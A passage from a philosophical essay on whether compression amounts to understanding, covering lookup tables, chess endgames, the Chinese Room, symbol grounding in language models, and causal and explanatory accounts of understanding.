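The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence, since one can also reduce a heap of sand to a single grain without crossing one. A more serious problem is that the compiler has to carry out Aunt Bertha's reasoning for every possible conversation to work out the replies in advance. If carrying out that reasoning amounts to thinking, the thinking happens during the rewriting, and the table records the results. McDermott himself disqualifies any table written by a team of actors, arguing that the judge would really be communicating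 with the actors after a delay. His own table seems to be a recording of the original program in the same sense.

The Summation Room makes the loss easier to see, because McDermott's steps would also turn Book B into Book A. If a misprint in Book B gives 13 as the sum of 7 and 5, every calculation that looks up those two digits goes wrong at that step, and correcting the one entry repairs them all. A misprint in Book A spoils only one sum, because each answer is stored separately. Book B's use of the same information in an enormous number of answers is a good candidate for what the table is missing, although nobody could discover this difference by asking for sums from accurate copies of the two books.

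In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that Block's machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. On his view, the example even supports a version of behaviourism.

The machine does behave oddly in some ways. A table finished last year contains no sensible reply about this morning's news, and the machine cannot reply at all once its hour is up. The tree version would also give identical answers to two judges who said the same things. Block considered the first two oddities and replied that an intelligent castaway would know nothing of recent events either, and that no human being could pass a test lasting five hundred years. Those replies are reasonable, but the table's competence is still less robust than that of the woman it imitates, so the two differ in behaviour.

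Ben-Yami's position is harder to defend in the Summation Room. Both books give the same answer for every list they cover, and as written both fail on a list of twenty-one numbers. They differ in how easily someone could extend them. A behaviourist might count ease of extension as a further capacity, but Book B has it because of how its procedures work.

### Whether compactness is enough

Excluding lookup tables is a modest achievement for a theory of understanding. Block doubted that a compact mechanism would be enough for understanding, and described a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in their body. Its memory doesn't have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so it passes the test that the table fails. He suggested that a machine typing out philosophy this way would be calculating trajectories, not doing philosophy.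 This is weak evidence, because intuitions about such a machine vary, and Shieber reports that Block later thought the suggestion went too far. The machine is also compact only compared with the table, since a human body contains around 10²⁸ atoms.

Chess gives a more realistic case, because for some endgames a complete table is small enough to build. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino discuss the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen can nearly always win. In the 1970s Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs computed a table of about 4 million positions that gave the best play for both sides. At a meeting in Toronto in 1977, the International Masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day played the side with the queen and repeatedly failed to beat the table's defence. They wanted to know the ideas behind it, but neither the program nor Thompson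 could provide any.

Van Emden and Vellino agree with Searle that no thought goes into looking up a move. But the table is only one end of a range of programs, all of which play the ending perfectly:

| Program | Memory | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Table of every position | Most | Least |
| Rules that match types of position to moves | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rules that match types of position to intermediate goals, with a short search for each goal | Moderate | Moderate |
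| Rules of chess and a search of the whole game tree | Least | Most |

In chess, an intermediate goal might be to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Such goals save much work because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves. If every position allowed ten moves, looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 10²⁰ sequences, while four searches of five moves each would mean examining 400,000.

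The program that searches the whole tree is the most compact, but compactness isn't sufficient for understanding. The program contains only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other. A beginner who has just learned the rules has the same information, and so has a complete and very short description of perfect play. A master has to remember more, including which positions to aim for and why, but understands the ending far better. Similarly, running Thompson's table through a file compressor would make it shorter without adding any ideas about chess.

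A defender of compression can reply that the beginner can't unpack the description, so its measured length should increase with running time. The standard rate is one bit for each doubling of running time, so a search of 10³⁰ steps adds about 100 bits, the length of a dozen characters of code. Any useful advice about the queen and rook ending is longer than that, so the full search would still have the shorter total length.

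Van Emden and Vellino base the charge on the price of computers. Processing and memory both cost money, and each becomes less useful as more is added. They argue that the cheapest machine able to play the ending would therefore run a program from the middle of the range, which uses something like concepts. They add that natural selection might favour such programs for similar reasons. This explains why a creature with limited time and memory would develop ideas about chess, but it makes the best program depend on the price of hardware, so if memory became cheap enough, the best program would be the lookup table.

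Van Emden and Vellino also borrow a standard from the AI researcher Donald Michie that doesn't depend on price. A program lies in the "human window" if people can both follow its reasoning and carry it out. Anyone could use Thompson's table like a telephone directory, but its entries give no reason for any move. The full search makes sense to anyone who knows the rules, but nobody could finish it. Programs between these two extremes can meet both conditions. Like Wilkenfeld's definition, this standard depends on human abilities, and it has the same difficulty with machines. Van Emden and Vellino claim only that features which explain a program's moves are necessary for its behavior to count as cognition.

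## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

Levesque devised the Summation Room to answer an argument by the philosopher John Searle, who held that nobody can learn what symbols mean just by following rules for handling them. If Searle is right, the number of rules makes no difference. A system could compress a text very well and still not understand what it is about, because nothing would connect the words to the things they refer to. Philosophers and AI researchers call this connection grounding.

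### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, and the programs could make similar inferences.

Searle, who couldn't read Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a story in Chinese, questions about it in Chinese, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules to produce more symbols, which people outside read as answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he would have no idea that the story was about a hamburger. He would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough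 for understanding.

Some AI researchers replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. This assumes that a person always knows what he understands. Levesque's example puts that in doubt, because someone who memorises Book B can add without knowing it. But addition is a favourable case for this objection, because adding is just carrying out the right procedure, while it seems to take more than a procedure for a word to be about hamburgers.

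In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than only for the people who interpret them. He compared the system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He proposed tying the names of categories to what the system senses. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treated the dictionary as a network of words linked by their definitions. Because the definitions are circular, nobody could learn the whole dictionary from them alone, but a learner who already knew a suitable small set of words could learn the rest.

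The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies to both speakers in each other's place. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't learn meanings from the messages alone, because meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

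Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they consider an octopus whose replies are so good that the castaways never notice who is writing them. This makes the objection stronger because it no longer depends on the octopus making mistakes. The octopus can discuss coconuts as well as anyone, but it has never encountered one and couldn't pick one out on the beach.

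### Renaming every word

Code length offers a way to make the objection precise. Take a body of text D and a one-to-one renaming r, which replaces each word with another wherever it occurs. Given any predictor M of the original text, one can build a predictor Mᵣ of the renamed text that undoes the renaming, consults M, and renames the result. It gives the renamed text exactly the probability that M gives the original, so

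−log₂ Mᵣ(r(D)) = −log₂ M(D).

The new predictor has to store the renaming, which takes at most log₂(50,000!) ≈ 708,000 bits, or 89 kilobytes, for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Even this cost disappears if the system learns from the renamed text to begin with. An untrained language model treats its vocabulary as a list of arbitrary numbers, so it would learn either text equally well if its starting weights were rearranged to match. (Real models read tokens, which are often parts of words, so the renaming would have to apply to tokens.)

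Suppose "east" and "west" were swapped throughout a library of English text. In the new library, the sun rises in the west and California lies east of New York. A system trained on this library could predict it exactly as well as another system predicts the original, even though "east" refers to opposite directions in the two. Code length on text alone therefore cannot determine what words refer to.

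That conclusion is narrower than Searle's. Renaming changes the labels but preserves every relation among them, so "west" occurs with "sunrise" just as "east" did before. Someone could hold that a word refers to whatever fits its place in the whole pattern, in which case "west" in the renamed library means east. To rule this out, an objector must also claim that the same pattern can fit different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière trace this point to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Max Newman. For example, a list of increasing numbers could describe temperatures, ages or prices. Structural matches of this kind are too easy to find to establish what a representation is about.

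The argument also leaves open whether something other than the pattern, such as where the words came from, could determine what they refer to. And it doesn't show that understanding always requires reference.

### How much the pattern can fix

A library contains far more structure than an ordered list. If text is a projection of the world, as Sutskever says, it may contain traces of so many relations that very few interpretations fit them all. And someone who had read only the renamed library could correct every mistake about "east" and "west" by watching one sunrise.

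Experiments support the idea that a few known links between words and the world can determine many others. AI models represent a word or picture as a list of numbers called an embedding, and give similar items similar numbers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Aho and colleagues in which a simulated learner knew which pictures went with a few words. It then had to match two new words to two new pictures by comparing how each resembled the items it knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and 90% with 83. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

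Schnaus and colleagues matched names to groups of pictures without using any known pairs. With ten categories, there are 3,628,800 possible assignments. They looked for the one in which the similarities among the names best matched the similarities among the groups of pictures, and in the best case they got all ten right. A faster method that could handle larger problems correctly labelled 51.1% of the pictures in a standard ten-category test, where guessing would give 10%.

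These results are good evidence that patterns in text limit what the words could stand for. But all the experiments supplied pictures for the text to match. Like the study of dictionaries, they suggest that a system needs very little contact with the world, not that it needs none.

Matching also works only as far as language and pictures have the same structure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of reality. They tested it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped.

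Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026) found an overlap of 13.5% between vision and language models on this set, compared with about 1% by chance. When they searched 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still overlapped by 35% to 62%. In a small collection, both kinds of model may match a car with any other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. The overlap stayed stable when the lists of matches grew in proportion to the collection, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and vision models agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words.

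Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer matched vision models better. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend with careful human-written descriptions. Scores on a general-knowledge exam then correlated at 0.66 with agreement between language and vision models, and at 0.59 even when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. This weakens one of Koepke and colleagues' criticisms. But Herbst and colleagues again compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns broad categories too.

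*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which separately trained models must learn the same representation, up to a rotation. Both kinds of data must depict the same world, and the pairs of examples used in training must relate the same states of it. But according to *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), pictures and language carry different information, so things that are similar in one may be dissimilar in the other, whatever the models' size. These findings are compatible because the theorem needn't apply to details that captions leave out.

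*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* also reports that a text model with 109 million parameters, which learns by predicting representations instead of the next word, scored 0.184 for agreement with a vision model. The highest score among the ordinary language models was 0.154, from a model 660 times larger. The small model had read text that accompanied pictures on the web, which may account for part of its advantage. Even so, the result matters for the compression view, because predicting text better doesn't seem to be the most direct way to find the structure that text shares with pictures.

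### Inherited reference

People use the name "Napoleon" to refer to someone they have never met. On a theory associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, they can do so because their use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to Napoleon. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two attempts to extend this theory to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text consists of words with a history of referring to things. Koch argues that a model can inherit the reference of names and some other terms by continuing that history.

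The view that words inherit their reference from earlier uses is compatible with the renaming argument's conclusion. On this view, every "west" in the renamed library still refers to east, whatever the code length, because it descends from somebody's use of "east". Inherited reference may therefore give the language model's words meaning, but it doesn't support identifying understanding with a short description, because the history that fixes the reference isn't part of the description.

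Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reference takes more than a causal chain. For a state inside a system to refer to something, it must carry information about that thing and have the function of doing so, which makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no such function and can't be mistaken. Training a model to predict the next word seems to give it only the function of predicting words correctly. But developers also train models on people's rankings of their answers, partly for truthfulness, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of making true statements. However, people can only reward answers that seem true to them, so the training may instead give the model the function of seeming truthful.

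*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already connected the words to the world. On this view, a model adds nothing to that connection and can lose some of it by making things up. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) similarly argues that learning meanings from words depends on learning meanings through the senses and action.

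Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most people also depend on others for their knowledge of enriched uranium, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. The comparison is fair but limited. A person who reads about uranium already knows from experience what "heavy" and "metal" mean, while a model trained only on text has to depend on others for those meanings too.

Referring to something also takes too little knowledge to count as understanding it. Someone who overhears the name "Peano" and asks who that was has already referred to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly leave aside whether language models understand anything. Rhee adds that a chain of past uses doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. In Rhee's view, that takes an organised set of associations, which training stores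 as numerical relations inside the model. These associations give the model at most a derivative kind of reference, but a system that merely repeats a name lacks them.

### Understanding relations without reference

In some subjects, it may not matter what the words refer to. In the projective plane, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. Swapping "point" and "line", and changing the verbs to match, turns every theorem into another theorem. Even a complete list of the theorems wouldn't show which word stands for the dots in a diagram and which for the strokes, but a student who could prove them would understand the subject.

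Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something similar for words such as "and" and "or", whose meanings consist in their logical relations. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes much further and calls referential grounding a myth. In a borrowed comparison, it likens trying to ground "cat" in the outside world to trying to add a real cat to every dictionary.

Those who think grounding is necessary can accept that a model trained on text learns the geometry of relations between words, yet deny that this connects the word "cat" to cats. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, argues that words rest on abilities such as recognising things, telling them apart and handling them. He therefore proposes testing a robot on everything people can do in the world, since exchanging messages tests only verbal abilities. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026)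 describes words as indices that readers look up in their own perception, so a system loses whatever it can't look up.

How much understanding is lost without direct experience depends on the subject. Someone who knew how the Moon's gravity, the Earth's rotation and the shape of a coast combine to raise the sea could understand much about tides without ever having seen one, but a person who had only read about the taste of coffee would miss most of what there is to understand about it. The octopus might then have a real but partial understanding of life on the islands, even though it couldn't find a coconut. To deny this, one would have to show that relations learned from text aren't relations among things in the world, which brings back the question of how words come to refer.

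### Images, sound and action

Many current models differ from the octopus because developers train them on images and sound as well as text, and let them act through software tools. Searle imagined himself inside a robot with a camera and movable arms. He would receive symbols from the camera and send out symbols that moved the arms, without knowing where the first came from or what the second did. He concluded that the camera and arms added no understanding, because he would still only be matching symbols by their shapes.

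The renaming argument applies to images too. If a fixed one-to-one rule replaced every pixel value with another, a predictor adjusted for that rule would compress the images just as well. So although training on images gives a system far more structure to find, code length still doesn't determine what the images are of.

This doesn't count against machines alone, because one could recode the signals in a person's optic nerve in the same way. If human words refer to things, it must be partly because of what causes those signals and what people do in response, and a camera's signals have causes too. Searle holds that brains have causal powers that a program can't supply by itself, but he leaves the questions of what those powers are and whether other materials could have them to future research.

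Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person senses and does from birth, and a model that learns to predict the recordings of millions of people. This model would have much more information about the world than a language model, but it would still be learning from records of other people's lives. They conclude that training on several kinds of data is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. By their standard, a text-only model trained on human rankings has a better claim to refer than CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, because CLIP has no clear function that depends on the facts. Their claim about CLIP is doubtful, since a caption can be wrong about a picture.

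Research on how joint training affects a model's representations has produced mixed results. Herbst and colleagues found that, on detailed captions, separately trained vision and language models could agree on over 30% of nearest neighbours. That was more than the image and text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, even though both systems were trained to match pictures with captions. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer system of that kind, did better than the separate models. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* links poor agreement to the mistakes such systems make.

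*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that neither training on several kinds of data nor looking up documents had closed the grounding gap in systems documented by early 2026. Scores for agreement between models can't show whether the gap has closed, because they compare one set of representations with another, and Searle would regard both as symbols.

Renaming that makes no difference to predicting text can matter when a system acts. If a system trained on the renamed library is driving a car, a passenger might ask in ordinary English to go east. If the system matches "east" with the side of the map where its library puts California, it will drive west. Swapping "copy" and "delete" would likewise be harmless in a text but do damage on a real computer. Renaming makes no difference only while everything the system deals with has been renamed too, which isn't true of roads and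 files.

When a system can act, it matters whether the results of its actions change the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "dax", and then earned rewards for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words refer to objects in that virtual world. They contrast the agent with SayCan, in which a language model turns a request for an apple into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures don't train the language model, so they don't help to ground its words.

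By the same reasoning, letting an already trained model use tools would do less to connect its words to the world than training it on whether its actions succeed. Such training could connect its words to the files and programs it acts on, though it would still rely on what people say about uranium. Someone who holds that compression is understanding could add the record of those actions and their outcomes to the data. But the record would compress just as well if its names were consistently changed, and the mistake would show only when the system next had to act.

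## The view that understanding requires explanation

A system that acts needs to know what its actions will cause, and it may not be able to learn this from a record of which things usually occur together. Many philosophers distinguish understanding from mere prediction on this basis. On their view, to understand something is to grasp why it happens, so a short description contributes to understanding only if it also explains.

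Kelp divides accounts of scientific understanding into two camps. Explanationists hold that understanding consists in knowing correct explanations, and manipulationists hold that it involves a particular kind of ability. Code length doesn't obviously measure either that knowledge or that ability.

### Grasping an explanation

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that to understand scientifically why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Young-earth creationists may follow every step of their story that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year, but they don't understand how the canyon formed, because the story is false. Strevens also says that a person who knows Newton's laws, and knows on good authority that Kepler's laws follow from them, doesn't understand Kepler's laws without seeing how they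 follow.

A correct explanation need not be literally true in every part. The ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero. Strevens reads this as a true claim that those forces make no difference to whether the gas approximately obeys Boyle's law. A good explanation, like a good compression, can therefore be short because it leaves things out. But its contents depend on what makes a difference to the outcome, not on what saves the most bits. The lead insert explained the biased coin's behaviour, even though knowing about it shortened the record of tosses by almost nothing.

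Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a physics student who has a correct explanation without fully grasping it. A block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls it straight down, so another force must help to turn its motion along the slope. The slope supplies this force by pushing on the block at right angles to its surface. The student can learn by rote to draw the correct arrow for this force and answer every exam question about slopes, and can have excellent grounds for believing the answers, yet still not see why the force is there. Strevens proposes that to grasp a property is to be able to recognise instances of it. Such a student would not recognise the same kind of force in an unfamiliar setting. This diagnosis is sensible, but predictors can also be good at recognising instances, so the proposal gives no reason in principle to exclude them.

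According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills holds that understanding requires "cognitive control" of the connection between a claim and the reason for it, which includes being able to draw a variety of conclusions from that connection. Recognizing the reason is not enough, because a person can believe on someone's word that giving to charity is right *because* we owe help to the very needy, and have only a dim idea of how the two claims are connected.

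Kareem Khalifa takes a less demanding view, on which students who memorise a correct explanation have some understanding and gain more as they learn further details and better explanations. According to Galli (2023), Khalifa's fuller account holds that understanding requires a correct explanation and improves in proportion to how much correct explanatory information a person has. On this account, understanding can grow as a person acquires more information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it grows as descriptions get shorter.

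Explanation-based accounts also do well with single events, which gave Wilkenfeld trouble. His daughter knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long, so she has a correct explanation, whether or not she has compressed anything. Some philosophers would still say this is not enough for understanding. Bradford Skow argues that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid without understanding why it did, if they have no idea how acid turns the paper red. Stephen Grimm answers that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook understands why their eyes are watering if they know they are chopping onions, even if they know no chemistry.

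Henk de Regt's account comes closest to the compression view. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that is consistent, fits the evidence and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible if, for example, scientists can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who knows the kinetic theory can see, without calculating the amount, that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt says that understanding consists in being able to use a theory to generate predictions, and that the theory must be intelligible but need not be true.

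This makes prediction central, but the predictions must come from people who can see where a theory leads. A network that forecasts the weather perfectly would not by itself give meteorologists that ability. The reviewer objects that a just-so story could be intelligible, consistent and in line with the evidence. Strevens can reject such a story as incorrect, but de Regt has given up that option.

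### Seeing a wet street and wetting one

The philosopher James Woodward offered a more exact test in *Making Things Happen* (2003). An explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different, particularly under an intervention. An intervention is a change that sets one thing directly and affects the outcome only through that thing. If some intervention on X would change Y, then X causes Y.

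A small example shows how code length can miss this. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, and that a street is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The street is then wet on 26% of all days:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Rainy, wet days make up 18% of the total, so the chance of rain given a wet street is 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.69. One can encode a rainy, wet day by stating either the rain or the wetness first.

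| | Rain first | Wetness first |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the first fact | −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.32 | −log₂ 0.26 ≈ 1.94 |
| Bits for the second fact, given the first | −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 | −log₂ 0.69 ≈ 0.53 |
| Total | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The totals are equal because the probabilities multiply to 0.18 in either order. The same holds for every other kind of day, and the average code length is about 1.19 bits a day in both orders. A model in which rain causes wet streets and a model in which wet streets cause rain therefore encode this record equally well, however long it gets.

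Someone who sees a wet street should raise the chance of rain from 0.2 to about 0.69, but someone who hoses the street should leave it at 0.2. The recorded probabilities don't determine which figure applies when somebody has just wetted the street. Noting the time of each event wouldn't always settle it either, because a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Mulnix (2011), in *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*, uses the barometer to make a related point, that good grounds for expecting a storm don't explain why it is coming.

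### Whether compression can recover causes

Defenders of compression can answer that the record is too narrow. Suppose it also includes 100 days, marked as such, on which someone hosed the street because of a coin toss. The model in which rain wets streets still gives rain a probability of 0.2 on those days, and needs about 0.72 bits a day to record whether it rained. The model in which wet streets cause rain gives it a probability of 0.69 and needs about 1.47 bits a day. Over the 100 days, the correct causal model uses about 74 fewer bits.

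The reply depends on how the data came about. The record must show on which days somebody hosed the street, and the choice of days must not depend on the weather. If people hosed the street only in dry spells, rain would hardly ever fall on hosed days, and a compressor could model hosing as preventing rain. Hosing must also change nothing else that matters.

Even then, the wrong model could catch up by adding a note of about 3 bits that rain has a chance of 0.2 on hosed days, so the causal model's real advantage here is tiny. The advantage becomes large only when there are many variables to change. With ten yes-or-no variables, each of which an experimenter can switch on, switch off or leave alone, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible experiments. A model that corrects its predictions one experiment at a time could need a note for each, while a causal model reuses the same ten mechanisms. This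 is a strong reply, but it makes causal knowledge worth the bits needed to encode it only for someone who has, or expects, data from many different interventions.

*Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (2010), by Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, presents a way to use compression to find causes without interventions. They call two objects independent if the shortest description of one doesn't help shorten the description of the other. Under their algorithmic Markov condition, once we have the shortest descriptions of an object's direct causes, descriptions of anything except its effects can't help shorten the object's own description.

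They add a further assumption about probabilities: nature fixes how often a cause occurs separately from how the cause produces its effect. Let C be the cause, E the effect and K the Kolmogorov complexity. Then, up to a constant,

K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E)).

The two descriptions on the left have nothing in common, so giving both involves no repetition. Those on the right may overlap. In the example, the causal model needs the fractions 1/5, 9/10 and 1/10. Reversing it gives 13/50, 9/13 and 1/37, which take longer to write down because each combines the frequency of rain with how rain wets streets.

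The rain example, however, makes the method look more effective than it is. Whoever made up the example chose round fractions for the causal model and could as easily have chosen them for the reversed one. Measured frequencies would not be round in either direction. Richer data give the method more evidence of causal direction. In a survey of towns, the spread of altitudes depends on the landscape, and the fall in temperature with height depends on the atmosphere, so neither should help to describe the other. The spread of temperatures, by contrast, depends on both the landscape and the atmosphere.

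The inference fails if someone or something has tuned a mechanism to its causes, as an engineer does when matching a heating system to the local climate. It can also fail if the model leaves out a common cause. Nobody can compute the shortest descriptions, so researchers have to use substitutes, which may give a different answer. But where the assumptions hold, the result matters for the dispute because the evidence about causes is in the length of the *model*, L(M), which most evaluations of language models leave out.

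### An oracle for every experiment

One could extend the compressionist's first reply to a system that predicts the result of every possible intervention. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagined such a system, an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but gives no explanations. Deutsch argues that science would not be finished, because people would still have to think of experiments to ask about. If they gave the oracle the design of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but they would have to work out how to prevent the explosion.

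Deutsch adds that we already have something like this oracle in the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we carry out, yet we still need theories. He also points out that scientists reject most theories without testing them. For example, the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold makes a clear prediction, but nobody tests it because it doesn't explain how the grass would work.

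The argument is convincing as a case against treating prediction as the whole aim of science, but weaker as a case that the oracle's owners would be stuck. They could ask whether the ship would still explode with a thicker fuel line or a cooler engine, and the answers would be exactly what Woodward's test requires. By changing one part at a time, they could find out which parts mattered. A computer could even improve the design without any explanation, by keeping every change that the oracle predicted would help. An explanation would greatly reduce the searching, since a ship with 100 parts and two options for each has about 10³⁰ possible designs. But Deutsch goes too far in suggesting that nobody could begin to improve the ship without first understanding it.

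The oracle also needn't compress anything. It could be a lookup table, or as large as the world it predicts. Someone who thinks understanding is compression can therefore agree with Deutsch and say that scientists would then look for the shortest program behind its answers. But if the aliens gave them that program as a long string of machine code, the scientists would have a second oracle and no more understanding. They would need to be able to follow the program, which is why Wilkenfeld counts only descriptions that a person can unpack.

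### Whether unifying is the same as explaining

The unification theories of Friedman and Kitcher, forerunners of the compression view, make it similarly hard to distinguish causes from effects. Given the sun's angle, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow as easily as the length of the shadow from the height. Kitcher replied that we already explain the sizes of things by how they were made or grew. This pattern of argument also covers objects that cast no shadow, so adding a pattern that starts from shadows would yield no new conclusions.

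In 1992 the philosopher Eric Barnes answered with laws that work equally well forwards and backwards in time. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' positions in 2100 from their positions and speeds today, or their positions today from their positions and speeds in 2100. These two patterns of reasoning use the same laws and reach the same conclusions, so neither unifies more than the other, yet the Moon's position in 2100 doesn't explain this year's eclipse.

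Barnes's point applies directly to code length. A single state of the solar system, together with the laws, describes its whole history, and a description that starts from an earlier state is not obviously shorter than one that starts from a later state. Janzing and Schölkopf's method is little help with so few bodies. De Regt accepts that in some contexts a shadow does explain a flagpole's height, which, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks, concedes the point rather than solving the problem. A better response would be to add causal direction to the theory, but then unification would no longer determine what explains what.

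Barnes also criticised Friedman for what he called derivational skepticism, the thesis that deriving a fact from others never by itself makes it less mysterious, because the chain of premises always ends in something mysterious. Mulnix replies that Friedman was concerned with our understanding of the world as a whole. Derivation alone isn't enough, as Khalifa shows in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* with a sound argument that explains nothing: either parity is conserved in strong interactions or unicorns exist, unicorns don't exist, and so parity is conserved. But Friedman's view seems wrong about single events. Someone who learns that faulty wiring burned down a house understands the fire better at once, whether or not this reduces the number of unexplained facts.

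In *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, Shaffer (2020) objects that reducing the number of basic beliefs doesn't guarantee that anyone understands them. He adds that finding the simplest arrangement of everything a community believes would take far more computing power than any community has. This difficulty is worse for the identity claim, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The simple view, for its part, implies that nobody can understand why a fundamental theory is true, because nothing explains it. Strevens accepts this consequence for general relativity, if it is a fundamental theory. Physicists would then understand it only in the sense that they can use it to explain other things.

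Paul Humphreys (1993) asked whether greater unification always brings greater understanding, and argued from logic that it doesn't. His example was the Sheffer stroke (↑, or "not both"), which can replace every other connective. Nicod's single axiom reads:

(A ↑ (B ↑ C)) ↑ ((D ↑ (D ↑ D)) ↑ ((E ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ E) ↑ (A ↑ E)))).

Hardly anything could be more unified, but a student who wanted to understand "and", "or" and "not" would learn much more from an ordinary textbook.

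Queloz and Beckmann reply that the stroke loses in the data what it saves in the model. The clearest example is "A if and only if B", which takes three symbols in ordinary notation. Their translation takes 23, not counting brackets, and even the shorter (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)) takes 11.

A compressor could avoid most of that extra length by defining "and", "or" and the other connectives once and then using them as abbreviations. This helps Queloz and Beckmann, because the shortest code for everyday reasoning then brings back the familiar connectives. Their reply works less well for Nicod's axiom. If the data are the theorems of logic, a program can generate all of them from his axiom as well as from a longer list of axioms. His axiom makes the proofs harder to find and follow, but this affects code length only if the proofs are part of the data. Humphreys's objection therefore still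 applies to anyone who measures understanding by how short a theory is and ignores how hard it is to derive the results from it.

### Understanding without explanation

Peter Lipton argued that people can understand why something happens without having an explanation of it. One of his examples is a person who uses an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The person may come to see why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, but be unable to put it into words and need the orrery to show anyone else. Lipton thought that something nobody can put into words, even to themselves, can't be an explanation. Strevens replies that this person does grasp an explanation but is not the right person to communicate it.

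Another of Lipton's examples is Galileo's argument that heavy objects don't fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the pair is heavier than either stone and so should fall faster than the heavy one alone, which is a contradiction. The argument seems to show why weight makes no difference, though it doesn't explain what gravity is. Strevens accepts that it gives understanding, but only if the intuition behind it, that tying objects together doesn't change how they fall, is part of the correct explanation.

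Lipton's third case is a boxing match. Malloy, the better boxer, has agreed to lose to Wilson in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. Lipton claimed that a spectator who knows only about the deal can understand why Wilson won. This claim is hard to accept because the deal played no part in the knockout. Strevens denies that the spectator understands.

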